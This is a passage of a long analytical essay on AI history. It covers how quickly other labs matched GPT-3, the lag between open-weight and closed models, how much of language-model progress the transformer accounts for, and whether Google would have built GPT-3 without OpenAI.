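| Aug 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | 130 billion | Probably better |

PanGu-α was larger than GPT-3, but its makers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens. The training took 5 × 10²² operations, a sixth of GPT-3's total, so the model doesn't meet Cottier's definition. They may have stopped there because they ran out of time or money, or hit a technical problem they couldn't fix.

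Naver, a South Korean internet company, said it had brought in a supercomputer in October 2020, five months after GPT-3's announcement, and presented its HyperCLOVA model in May 2021. Estimates of the model's training compute differ by a factor of ten, and Cottier gave even odds that it was as capable as GPT-3. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, had reportedly raised $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo, so the model was a very large financial risk for the company. AI21 avoided some of the engineering work by using Nvidia's Megatron-LM code, as did Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience.

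Microsoft and Nvidia are the companies most likely to have kept scaling up language models regardless of how GPT-3 turned out. Each had held the record for the largest dense model before GPT-3, and their joint model had 31 times as many parameters as Microsoft's Turing-NLG from twenty months earlier. But Cottier doubts that they would have increased their spending so much if GPT-3 had been a disappointment.

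Cottier estimates that Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM, which it published later. An earlier Google model with 137 billion parameters probably performed worse than GPT-3. Lack of computing power can't explain the delay. A database that Cottier used lists the training compute of Meena, Google's chatbot of January 2020, as 1.1 × 10²³ operations. If that is right, GPT-3 took less than three times as much compute as a model Google had announced four months earlier. Meena would also meet the compute part of Cottier's definition of a GPT-3-like model, although he does not list it as one.

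By 2022, groups without much money could try to match GPT-3 if they found a sponsor. French research agencies gave computer time worth about €3 million to BigScience, an open collaboration that Hugging Face helped to start. A few dozen people worked on the design of its model, BLOOM, but perhaps only three worked on the engineering of the training run. On 26 April 2022, the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI offered a Tsinghua University team the chips it needed. The team began training GLM-130B on 768 A100s ten days later and announced the model on 4 August, 100 days after the offer. GLM-130B scored four points higher than GPT-3 on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

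EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, set out to replicate GPT-3. It first used chips that Google lent to researchers, but these were not enough, so it got free GPUs from CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its hardware. Its model GPT-NeoX-20B took about 9.3 × 10²² operations to train, just under Cottier's threshold. Sid Black, who did most of the work on it, told Cottier that the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 with more GPUs. Cottier was more sceptical, because a larger run would have caused problems the group had never faced.

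A shortage of chips may only partly explain why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters. One member says the group stopped partly because it did not want to take part in a race. Both reasons could be true, since it is easier to decide against a larger model when the chips to train it are scarce. But some groups may have trailed by choice, and we can't tell from a lag alone whether a group chose to stop or tried and failed.

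Cottier lists 12 GPT-3-like models after GPT-3 itself. Ten came from organisations without a safety mission, and the other two, Gopher and Chinchilla, came from DeepMind. So companies without a safety mission were able to build such models by 2021 or 2022.

### The means without the conviction

Cottier's findings on why labs followed make that record harder to interpret. Like Gwern, he concluded that Google and DeepMind had the means to build GPT-3. They lacked "the insight of how useful GPT-3-like models are", and of how predictably larger models improved. But he also found that publicity about GPT-3's capabilities did more than anything else to speed up the models that followed.

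The first finding suggests that AI progress did not depend on OpenAI alone, since Google could have built such a model without OpenAI's money or skill. The second suggests that Google needed OpenAI to prompt it. PaLM does not prove that Google would have built such a model anyway, because Google built PaLM after reading about GPT-3.

Few people foresaw GPT-3's gains, which surprised even Gwern, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The GPT-3 paper alone did not attract wide attention. OpenAI made it deliberately dull and published no blog post, and for six weeks Google searches for the model stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. Searches rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when people with early access began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working software.

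Cottier is very uncertain whether this excitement affected the leading labs, whose researchers could judge the paper for themselves. He has better evidence that GPT-3 itself affected them. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher whom the GPT-3 team thanked for early discussions, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that people at DeepMind began scaling up language models soon afterwards, for alignment research, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind's work therefore began independently of the GPT-3 paper, but Gopher probably came sooner because of GPT-3.

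Irving's account also weakens Gopher as evidence about labs without a safety mission. DeepMind is on the wide list of safety-motivated labs, and its team had started the work partly for safety reasons. Excluding DeepMind, the first possible match for GPT-3 is HyperCLOVA, which came 12 months after GPT-3's announcement. The first fairly clear match is Jurassic-1-Jumbo, which Cottier thinks AI21 finished training in about June 2021. So the fastest lab without a safety mission took roughly a year to match GPT-3, even with OpenAI's example to follow.

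### The estimate of six months

Cottier also estimates that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor the one on scaling laws, another actor would have taken six months to find either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. His 90% interval is one to 18 months.

This is a judgement, though he shows how he got there. He began by asking when people could have expected a model with GPT-3's training compute, going by what they knew just before it appeared. He combined three answers:

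- **The average trend.** He extended several trend lines for training compute, which reached GPT-3's level between 9 and 75 months after its actual date. His weighted average was 25 months.
- **The upper edge of the trend.** The largest language models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend predicted. A model that far above the line would have reached GPT-3's level only two months late.
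- **An expert's impression.** A researcher at an AI safety lab thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs towards such models about a year early.

He gave these answers weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

He then lowered the result to six months by intuition, partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with language models, told him GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising. He also thought compute trends did not fully reflect the growing interest in pretrained models since GPT-1 and BERT. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about Google's and DeepMind's plans at the time.

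The result depends heavily on the weights, and half the total weight goes to an answer of two months, which Cottier got by looking at how far the points on a chart lay above a line. Compute trends are also an indirect guide, because Cottier himself says that what Google and DeepMind lacked was belief in the method.

A six-month delay also seems too short for an equivalent model, because it would put one in November 2020. DeepMind finished Gopher only in December, even with GPT-3 to spur it on, and a lab without that example would hardly have been faster. Cottier also estimates that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months. Adding that to Gopher's actual date gives June 2021, about 13 months after GPT-3, which is more believable and still within his interval. Six months is easier to believe for the scaling laws alone, because researchers can find them with much smaller models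 and the MIT group had nearly done so.

The estimate also assumes that OpenAI existed and trained GPT-3 in secret, so it does not measure how long a comparable model would have taken to appear without OpenAI.

### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Most measurements of catch-up time now concern open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

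For each day, Epoch's researchers took the open model with the highest score on their Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They then found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, which is a lenient standard. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

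Other estimates are similar in size:

- Epoch AI had put the average gap at three months for January 2023 to October 2025.
- Mozilla, which promotes open models, got 4.4 months in September 2026 from data on how long a task AI models can complete, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports.
- For hacking skills, the British government's AI Security Institute, AISI, found a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten in its earlier tests.
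- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar result for GLM-5.3. Its maker, Z.ai, is the same Zhipu AI that supplied the chips for GLM-130B. The estimate dates from 16 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind in December.

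The gap was sometimes longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, to match GPT-4. In the next big step, DeepSeek-R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, but did not fully catch up.

Gopher's seven-month lag behind GPT-3 is not directly comparable to Epoch's four-month figure, because DeepMind never released Gopher's parameters. The closest counterpart is the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, but that comparison is rough too. Cottier measured the response to a single, unusually large jump, whereas Epoch averages over a leading group that releases new models every few weeks. A follower in 2026 can also match a closed model on the index with a quite different design and much less compute.

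The 2026 figures may also be too low. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. Closed labs also do not always release their best models. DeepMind, for example, had Gopher for a year before publishing it.

The divide between open and closed models also doesn't separate labs by their mission. Google was founded without a safety mission, and its main models are closed. In Epoch's data, its Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026 scores 156.6, while Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two weeks earlier, scores 155.3. The difference is well within the margin of error, so Google was about level with Anthropic, which was founded for safety.

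Unlike Google in early 2020, a developer in 2026 doesn't need convincing that large language models are worth the money. Some followers can also train on the leading models' answers, a technique called distillation that only helps when there is a leader to copy. A lag of four months is good evidence that many companies can now repeat a result soon after they see it, but it is weaker evidence than Cottier's about which of them would have produced the result first.

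## How much of AI's progress the transformer accounts for

GPT-3, the models that matched it and the open models that now trail the leaders by a few months are nearly all transformers, an architecture invented at Google. But the people who built these models also had far more compute than anyone had in 2016, better training text and many smaller improvements, so we can't conclude from the transformer's wide use that the core of AI progress came from Google. If the transformer contributed only a little of the total, we learn little from the fact that a company without a safety mission invented it.

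Researchers measure the value of a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old method needs to match the new one. Suppose an LSTM reaches a certain error after 600 days on one GPU, and a transformer reaches the same error after 100. The transformer's gain is 6. If a lower error takes the LSTM 60,000 GPU-days and the transformer 2,000, the gain at that level is 30. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function *f*(*C*), where *C* is the compute the old method needs. Estimates of the transformer's importance differ mainly because some researchers take *f* to be constant and others let it grow with *C*.

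### A constant gain: nearly two years of progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, worked mostly from published results. They collected over 400 language models tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. About 231 came with enough detail to use. The team fitted a scaling law of much the same form as the MIT group's,

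error ≈ *A* / *N*ₑ^*α* + *B* / *D*ₑ^*β*

where *N*ₑ and *D*ₑ are the "effective" parameters and data. These grow exponentially with the date of publication, so a parameter in a 2022 model counts for more than one in a 2014 model. The fitted growth rate is the pace of algorithmic progress. By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, algorithms improved as much as 22,000 times more compute would have improved the models.

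To isolate the transformer, the team let the formula lower the error of every transformer by one fixed proportion. With 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent, the best fit was 4.6%. Error falls so slowly with compute that even this small reduction is worth 7.2 times more compute, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. As a share of the whole,

log 7.2 / log 22,000 ≈ 0.20

or about a fifth of nine years' progress, which is nearly two years. On this estimate, four-fifths of algorithmic progress came from something else.

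Ho and colleagues suspected that the transformer might have contributed more than they estimated, because it gave labs a convenient way to use large amounts of compute. They also had not controlled for text length, and transformers do better on long texts. They cite an earlier comparison on English-to-French translation, in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, though other improvements made in those three years must account for some of that gain.

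### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, trained the old and new designs themselves. The team included Jonathan Rosenfeld, who had shown in 2019 that small experiments could predict the results of large ones, and Neil Thompson, a co-author of the 2024 estimate. The figures here come from the latest version of their paper and differ a good deal from those first published in November 2025.

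They began with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, put back one older part at a time, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach an error of 5.3. Most parts mattered little. The newer way of marking word order was worth 1.44×, a newer activation function 1.17×, and newer learning-rate schedules less than 1.05×. Four changes whose separate effects implied a combined 3.55× were worth only 1.33× when the team reversed them all at once. The parts of each design probably suit one another, so putting a single old part into a new network does more damage than the part's age alone would explain.

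At this scale, the total gain from an LSTM to a modern transformer was 7.9×. The team added outside estimates of 2× for sparse models such as GShard, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76×, which falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 290.

To look for the missing factor, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on C4, the web text that Google had collected for T5. They set the irreducible error, which no model could avoid, at 1.9 and fitted a curve to the rest:

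LSTM: error ≈ 1.9 + 39.7 *C*^(−0.067)

2017-style transformer: error ≈ 1.9 + 74.9 *C*^(−0.089)

The transformer's exponent is larger, so its error falls faster as compute grows. Each gain in the table is how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with the compute in the first column. The table is calculated from the two curves, except for the last gain, which is the team's own figure.

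| Training compute (FLOP) | LSTM error | Transformer error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 5.82 | 5.36 | 6× |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.78 | 4.20 | 29× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.21 | 2.71 | 1,309× |

The gap in error stays at about half a unit across the whole range, but the compute needed to close it grows, because each further reduction in error takes the LSTM more compute than the last. A modern transformer's exponent (0.093) was close to that of the 2017 version, so later design improvements did not have this effect.

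### The Chinchilla correction

The team found one other change whose value grew with compute, a new way of dividing it between model size and training text. In March 2022 DeepMind published results from more than 400 models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, and concluded that Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using too much of any added compute for parameters. Under DeepMind's fitted formula, ten times the compute should go to a model about 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text, compared with 5.4 and 1.9 times under Kaplan's rule. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which did better on most tests than its earlier Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

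Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of the correction from DeepMind's formula instead of training more models. They put it at about 1.2× at 10²⁰ operations and 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²². At GPT-3's compute it would be about 11×, but only for a lab that had followed Kaplan's rule exactly. That rule would have given GPT-3 about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. OpenAI chose 175 billion and 300 billion, and Cottier estimated a saving of about 3× for the model OpenAI built. So 3.7× may overstate DeepMind's contribution.

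### Dividing the credit

The team estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 3,360×, the product of 352× for the step from the LSTM to a transformer balanced by Kaplan's rule, 3.7× for the rebalancing, and 2.6× for everything else. Their shares are easiest to compare in doublings. The total gain is 11.7 doublings, and the 352× step accounts for 8.5 of them.

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share | Made at | Safety-motivated, narrow list | Safety-motivated, wide list |
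|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% | Google | No | No |
| Rebalancing size and data | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% | DeepMind | No | Yes |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% | Google, universities and others | Mostly no | Mostly no |

On the narrow list, almost none of the measured gain came from safety-motivated labs. On the wide list about a sixth did.

Even that sixth is debatable, because DeepMind was partly correcting a mistake. Google had trained T5 in 2019 on about 90 tokens per parameter, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two. DeepMind's rule works out to roughly 20. If nobody had followed Kaplan's advice, there would have been less to correct. Comparing the LSTM directly with a well-balanced transformer gives a gain of 1,309×, or 88% of the doublings, all credited to Google's design.

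This accounting is unfair to OpenAI, which appears in it only as the source of the mistake. OpenAI's forecasts gave labs a reason to spend more, and its work on prompts made the resulting models useful, but neither reduces the compute needed to reach a given error. The accounting also covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, a year before OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that these models gain about as much from reasoning as they would from ten times more pretraining compute, though they cost more to run. Adding that gain, which equals 3.3 doublings, would lower the transformer's share to 56% and give OpenAI 22%. These shares mix two kinds of measurement, since the estimate for reasoning comes from test scores and the others come from prediction error, but they show how much the end date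 matters.

### How far to trust 72%

The experiments were tiny. The final runs took three days on eight V100 GPUs, and every network had fewer than 30 million parameters, less than half as many as the base translation model of 2017. The largest LSTM runs used around 10¹⁷ operations, so the 352× figure relies on extrapolating a trend line across five orders of magnitude.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the error at 10¹⁶ operations as measured. The total gain then ranges from 485× to 35,860×, but the transformer's share of the doublings stays between about 63% and 78% if the other two factors stay the same. In a harsher test, which also changes the error in the range the team had measured, the total could be as low as 17× and the transformer's share about a fifth. The first test is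 more reasonable because the small-scale results are the part we know best, so the transformer's large share is much better supported than the exact gain.

A better LSTM could narrow the gap. The team used a plain single-layer LSTM and left out later versions such as xLSTM. A two-layer LSTM did worse at every size they tried. However, they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas people have spent years finding good settings for transformers. But all the models saw passages of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens, so longer passages would probably have widened the gap.

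The growing gain also explains why the 2024 estimate was so much lower. Steven Byrnes (2026) gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the transformer is *N* times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10*N* times as efficient at the scale of 2025, and nobody improves the algorithms in between. Using their method, Ho and colleagues would still measure an extra tenfold improvement over those years and attribute it to the passage of time, although all of it came from a single invention and larger budgets. A commenter replied that the method could in principle avoid this, because the data include models of different sizes from the same years, but conceded that size and date are strongly correlated.

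Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10×, apart from the transformer and the right settings for it. He checked this guess against nanochat, a small transformer that matches GPT-2 on a set of tests and costs about $73 in rented chips to train, compared with $43,000 for the original. He splits the 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better algorithms, 2.5× from fitting the program to the chips and 8× from better text. The split is a guess he chose to fit the total, so it shows only that his view is consistent with the saving.

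Another commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only about six of more than forty innovations, and listed many from recent Chinese models. One of the paper's co-authors replied that those innovations came after the period being studied. The same commenter pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher matched two later families of open models on one test, using about a tenth of the compute they used. Byrnes thinks Gopher's much larger collection of books may explain the difference. Either way, DeepMind, a lab on the wide list, seems to have had an advantage that does not appear in any list of published inventions.

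Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, largely accepted the criticism. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, he writes that a few innovations whose value grows with scale may account for much of what he had measured as steady progress. He considers the extrapolation very bold and doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper. He also thinks better data explains a large part of the progress, partly because models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

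Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly. They trained seven generations of published model designs, from GPT-2 to the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, on seven generations of public text collections, and scored the results on easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, better text gave a 12× gain between 2019 and 2025, and better models gave 3.7×. The match with the figure for the Chinchilla correction is a coincidence. All seven designs are transformers, so the comparison leaves out the gain from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. It is therefore compatible with the finding that the transformer accounts for most of the progress since the LSTM, which is the right starting point for measuring how much Google's invention contributed. Patel and Han's result does suggest that 12% is too low for everything else, because the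 3,360× includes no gain from better data.

### The share that belongs to those who paid for compute

Because the transformer's gain appears only at scale, it is weaker evidence for the importance of Google's invention than it first seems. The 2017 design would become 1,309 times as efficient as an LSTM only if someone spent enough on it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that with 10¹⁶ operations, all the algorithmic progress of the period might be worth only 20×, less than the 32× from ten years of Moore's law. By this measure, the companies with the largest budgets gained a great deal from the transformer, while a university with a small budget gained little.

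The two fitted curves allow a rough division of the improvement between design and compute. An LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ operations has an error of 4.78, and a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² has an error of 2.71. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer lowers the error by 0.58 at the smaller scale and 0.50 at the larger one. Increasing the compute lowers it by 1.57 for the LSTM and 1.49 for the transformer. On average, the design accounts for about a quarter of the improvement and compute for the rest. Ho and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method, attributing 60–95% of the gains to larger models and more data. The transformer may well account for most algorithmic progress but only a minority of overall progress in language models.

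A quarter is probably too low, though, because these figures count operations but not the time they take. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time, so a run of 1.3 × 10²² operations might have taken too long to be practical, however many chips a lab bought. In that case, labs could not have used the extra compute without the transformer or another architecture that runs in parallel. Patel and Han make a similar point about later work on models, which they think was valuable mainly because it let labs use more compute at all.

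Some of the money for compute also came from outside safety-motivated labs. Google trained T5 in 2019 with 3.3 × 10²² operations, more than the amount at which Gundlach and colleagues calculate the 352× gain. By their curves, a well-balanced transformer's advantage over an LSTM would be about 1,900× at T5's compute and 4,000× at GPT-3's. OpenAI's larger budget therefore added roughly one doubling to the eleven or so that Google had already paid for, on top of the improvement that more compute brings to any model.

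Scale also affects who can recognise a good idea. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports University of Chicago research that found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also need the most compute to discover and validate. The transformer is a partial exception, because it already beat its rivals on eight GPUs.

### What would have served without it

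The transformer's gain over the LSTM shows how much progress would have been lost without it only if everyone had otherwise stayed with LSTMs. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute doubled every six months. At that rate, making up for the 352× gain with more compute alone would have taken a little over four years, if anyone had been willing to pay for it. A better substitute than the LSTM would have shortened the delay.

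*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from the research organisation Forethought, argues that if the transformer had not been invented when it was, the best substitute would have been the transformer itself, discovered later. Even a badly built transformer in 2026 might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so somebody would notice. This argument is convincing if compute would have kept growing at the same pace without transformers. But companies increased their spending on compute partly because transformers made good use of it, and with only LSTMs they might have stopped increasing it much sooner.

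The transformer's two main advantages were that it trains in parallel and gives direct access to distant words. A recurrent network can have the first of these if its memory changes in a simple enough way. Suppose each step only multiplies the old memory by one number and adds another:

*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ

where *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ depend on the current token alone. Two steps in a row give

*h*₂ = *a*₂*a*₁*h*₀ + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂)

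which has the same form as one step. A program can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and cover 1,000 tokens in about ten rounds. An LSTM does not allow this, because what it does at each step depends on its previous output in a more complicated way.

State-space models use this shortcut. They come from the mathematics of control systems, and Stanford researchers made them work on very long sequences in 2021. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University and Tri Dao of Princeton published in December 2023. They reported that a Mamba model with about three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. In 2024, LSTM inventor Sepp Hochreiter and his group in Austria followed with xLSTM, parts of which also train in parallel.

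These models lack the second advantage. Their memory has a fixed size, so they have trouble recalling an exact name or number from far back, much as the running total in the three-word example could keep only two keys fully apart. In 2024 Nvidia researchers compared eight-billion-parameter models of different designs, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure Mamba models did as well as a transformer on many tests but worse when they had to copy from the text or learn from examples in the prompt, the ability that made GPT-3 useful. A hybrid in which only 7% of the layers used attention beat the transformer on all twelve standard tests.

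Several companies have since built hybrids. In autumn 2025 Alibaba and the Chinese start-up Moonshot each released a model in which one attention layer in four is ordinary and the rest keep a fixed-size memory. MiniMax, another Chinese company, returned to full attention that October after trying a hybrid. The makers of the leading closed models publish little about their designs, but Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes one of them, wrote in 2025 of "the basic Transformer architecture that all of today's models use". So attention may be needed in only a small part of a network, but no leading model is known to do without it.

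These designs are weak evidence about a world without the transformer, because nearly all of them came later and borrowed its layout of layers, its pretraining recipe and often its attention. The fixed-memory layers in Alibaba's and Moonshot's models descend from work by Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber that compared attention with the fast networks of 1991. By 2023, researchers also knew that a large network trained to predict text could do remarkable things, which gave them a reason to look for a more efficient one.

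The designs that existed by 2017 are a better guide. Facebook had its convolutional translator. In November 2016, researchers at Salesforce had published a "quasi-recurrent" network, which did most of its computation with convolutions and kept only a simple running memory like the one above. It ran up to 16 times as fast as an LSTM and was about as accurate. Two companies without a safety mission therefore had designs that trained largely in parallel before Google published the transformer. Nobody has scaled either design far enough to know whether its advantage over the LSTM would have grown as the transformer's did.

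## From "invented elsewhere" to "would have happened anyway"

Even if one of the rival designs of 2016 and 2017 could have replaced the transformer, somebody would still have had to pay for very large versions of it. To show that AI progress did not depend on the safety-motivated labs, it is not enough to show where the transformer came from. The full argument has four premises:

1. A lab without a safety mission invented the transformer.
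2. Labs without a safety mission spread the design and built pretrained language models on it.
3. They had the means and a motive to make those models much larger.
4. They would have done so at about the same date if the safety-motivated labs had never existed.

If all of this is true, the safety-motivated labs made little difference to when the core of AI progress arrived. This conclusion depends most on what Google would have done without OpenAI, which the short version of the argument, "Google invented it, so it would have happened anyway", leaves out. We can largely establish from documents who invented the transformer and who spread it, but we can't look up what Google would have done.

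### Invention and spread

The premise about invention is true. Google owned DeepMind in 2017, and DeepMind is on the wide list of safety-motivated labs, but its researchers did not design the transformer. But the premise proves less than it seems to, because more compute improved language models more than the change of design did. Even if Google was certain to find the transformer, the date of GPT-3 could still have depended on someone else.

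The premise that the transformer spread outside safety-motivated labs is mostly true. Google and Facebook built BERT, T5 and RoBERTa, and Hugging Face distributed them. The exception is OpenAI's GPT-1, which came out before BERT and may have brought BERT forward by up to half a year.

OpenAI also influenced some of the large models that other companies built before GPT-3. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, part of Cottier's study, notes that Nvidia modelled its Megatron-LM closely on GPT-2. Nvidia then published its code, and a Brown University graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 said that with this code and enough money, a high school student could do it. Companies without a safety mission did spread the means of training large language models, but part of what they spread came from OpenAI.

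### Means and motive

Google had the means. In the Stanford eCorner talk *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had been developing its own AI chips for about twelve years and had data centres on a scale very few others could match.

Google had also used far more compute than usual on a language system before. A database that Cottier used lists GNMT, the recurrent translator of 2016, at 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, when the trend for language models was about 2 × 10¹⁹. Vaswani and colleagues' estimate for the French version of GNMT is about a fiftieth of that, but still seven times the trend. Google was evidently willing to spend a lot on compute when it had a product in mind.

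The cost of GPT-3 did not frighten everyone at Google, either. Noam Shazeer, speaking to The Batch while he still worked there, put the price of computation at between 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻¹⁸ dollars per operation. At that price, GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations would cost between $0.3 million and $3 million, well below Cottier's estimate of $12 million for the final run. Shazeer also calculated that running such a model costs roughly a millionth of a dollar per word, about a hundredth of what a reader pays per word for a paperback. He concluded that models could be made much larger and still have uses that paid for themselves.

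Google's motive for building a very large general model is less clear. Google wanted better translation and search, and transformers improved both, but nobody knew what product such a model would become. A chatbot that answered questions directly might take people away from the pages on which Google sold advertising. Brin also said Google was "too scared" to offer chatbots to the public because they say dumb things. That explains why Google did not release a chatbot, but it did not stop Google from training one, Meena.

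Researchers whose reputations depended on new ideas would also have had little reason to spend a year enlarging another team's network. David Luan ran engineering at OpenAI and later led Google's work on large language models. In *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a Latent Space podcast interview, he remembers helping Alec Radford finish the GPT-2 paper, which described the model in about a paragraph because it was an ordinary transformer decoder. He says they expected senior people in the field to hate the paper for its lack of novelty.

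OpenAI, by contrast, had a reason to make one enormous gamble because it was small. Luan says part of his job was to explain how OpenAI differed from a smaller version of Google Brain. His answer was to pick a few large scientific goals and pursue them whether or not the methods were new. Google Brain had no such need to stand out. So the labs without a safety mission had the means, but Google's motive was probably weaker than OpenAI's.

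### What people at Google saw in 2017

At least one person at Google wanted to build a larger model than GPT-3 three years before GPT-3 appeared. Łukasz Kaiser recalls that around the time of the transformer paper, Shazeer proposed that Google give up its search index, the catalogue of web pages behind every search, and train an enormous transformer instead. Even Kaiser, who had helped invent the transformer, thought this was ridiculous. According to Luan, Shazeer also gave a talk about wanting a trillion-parameter model, nearly six times the size of GPT-3.

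Jakob Uszkoreit, who makes the strongest claim on Google's behalf, has said that the company could realistically have had GPT-3, or even GPT-3.5, in 2019 or perhaps 2020. Google plausibly had the ability to do this. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, and Google had more chips than OpenAI.

But the argument requires that Google was likely to build GPT-3, and Uszkoreit does not say that. He said the real question was why Google did nothing with what it had seen, and that the answer was tricky. If Google could have built GPT-3 in 2019 and did not, ability was evidently not enough. His testimony therefore supports the premise about means but counts somewhat against the premise about the date.

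Sam Altman has said that when the transformer paper came out, he didn't think anyone at Google realised what it meant. Shazeer's proposal shows that at least one person did, but Altman's description fits the executives better. Several of the transformer's inventors later indicated that their bosses had rarely asked them for updates on the project, which senior management saw as one interesting piece of AI research among many. Brin told the Stanford audience that Google "for sure messed up" by not taking the transformer seriously enough and not investing in the compute to scale it.

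Luan describes an obstacle lower down in the company. Google Brain allocated its chips through the Brain Credit Marketplace, where researchers spent credits on chip time at prices that depended on demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to pause their own work. Luan thinks that if Google had given Shazeer half of its AI chips, "they would have destroyed us".

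Such a system suits many small projects but makes a single very large one difficult, even when nobody opposes it. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because some Google projects did get large amounts of compute. Google trained T5 with 3.3 × 10²² operations in 2019. If the database's figure for Meena is right, Google had also used more than a third of GPT-3's compute on that one chatbot by January 2020. Luan saw the marketplace from inside only after he had left OpenAI, so his account of what stopped Google in 2019 is partly an inference from later experience.

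Shazeer eventually got his trillion-parameter model in January 2021, when Google published the Switch Transformer, which had 1.6 trillion parameters. It was sparse, so it took far less compute than a dense model of that size. This fits a company slowly moving towards very large models better than one about to train its own GPT-3.

### Hindsight and self-interest

Nearly all these people were speaking after ChatGPT, when they knew that scaling had worked. Knowing this made it easy to say "we could have done it", because they no longer had to consider that the training run might have failed. In 2019, a manager with a few million dollars' worth of chip time had many other uses for it and no way of knowing which would succeed.

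Hindsight also makes the executives look more foolish than they were. Shazeer proposed replacing the product Google's business depended on with a kind of network that had so far been used mostly to translate sentences. Most proposals like that deserve rejection, but we don't hear about them because nobody interviews the people who made them.

Each witness also has something to gain. Altman's remark flatters his own company, because OpenAI looks more impressive if nobody at Google understood the transformer. Uszkoreit was one of the inventors, and in his version they had foresight and the fault lay with those who didn't act. Luan attributes OpenAI's success to focusing on a few big bets, which is what he was trying to get its researchers to do.

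Brin's admission is more credible because it goes against his interest. By December 2025, however, Google was again one of the leaders, so he risked little by making it. In the same answer he also claimed some of the credit for OpenAI's insight, since it came partly from "our people like Ilya". According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (2025), Altman said that Google could have smashed OpenAI if it had taken the company seriously in 2023. Both men therefore say that Google could have won but did not take the opportunity seriously.

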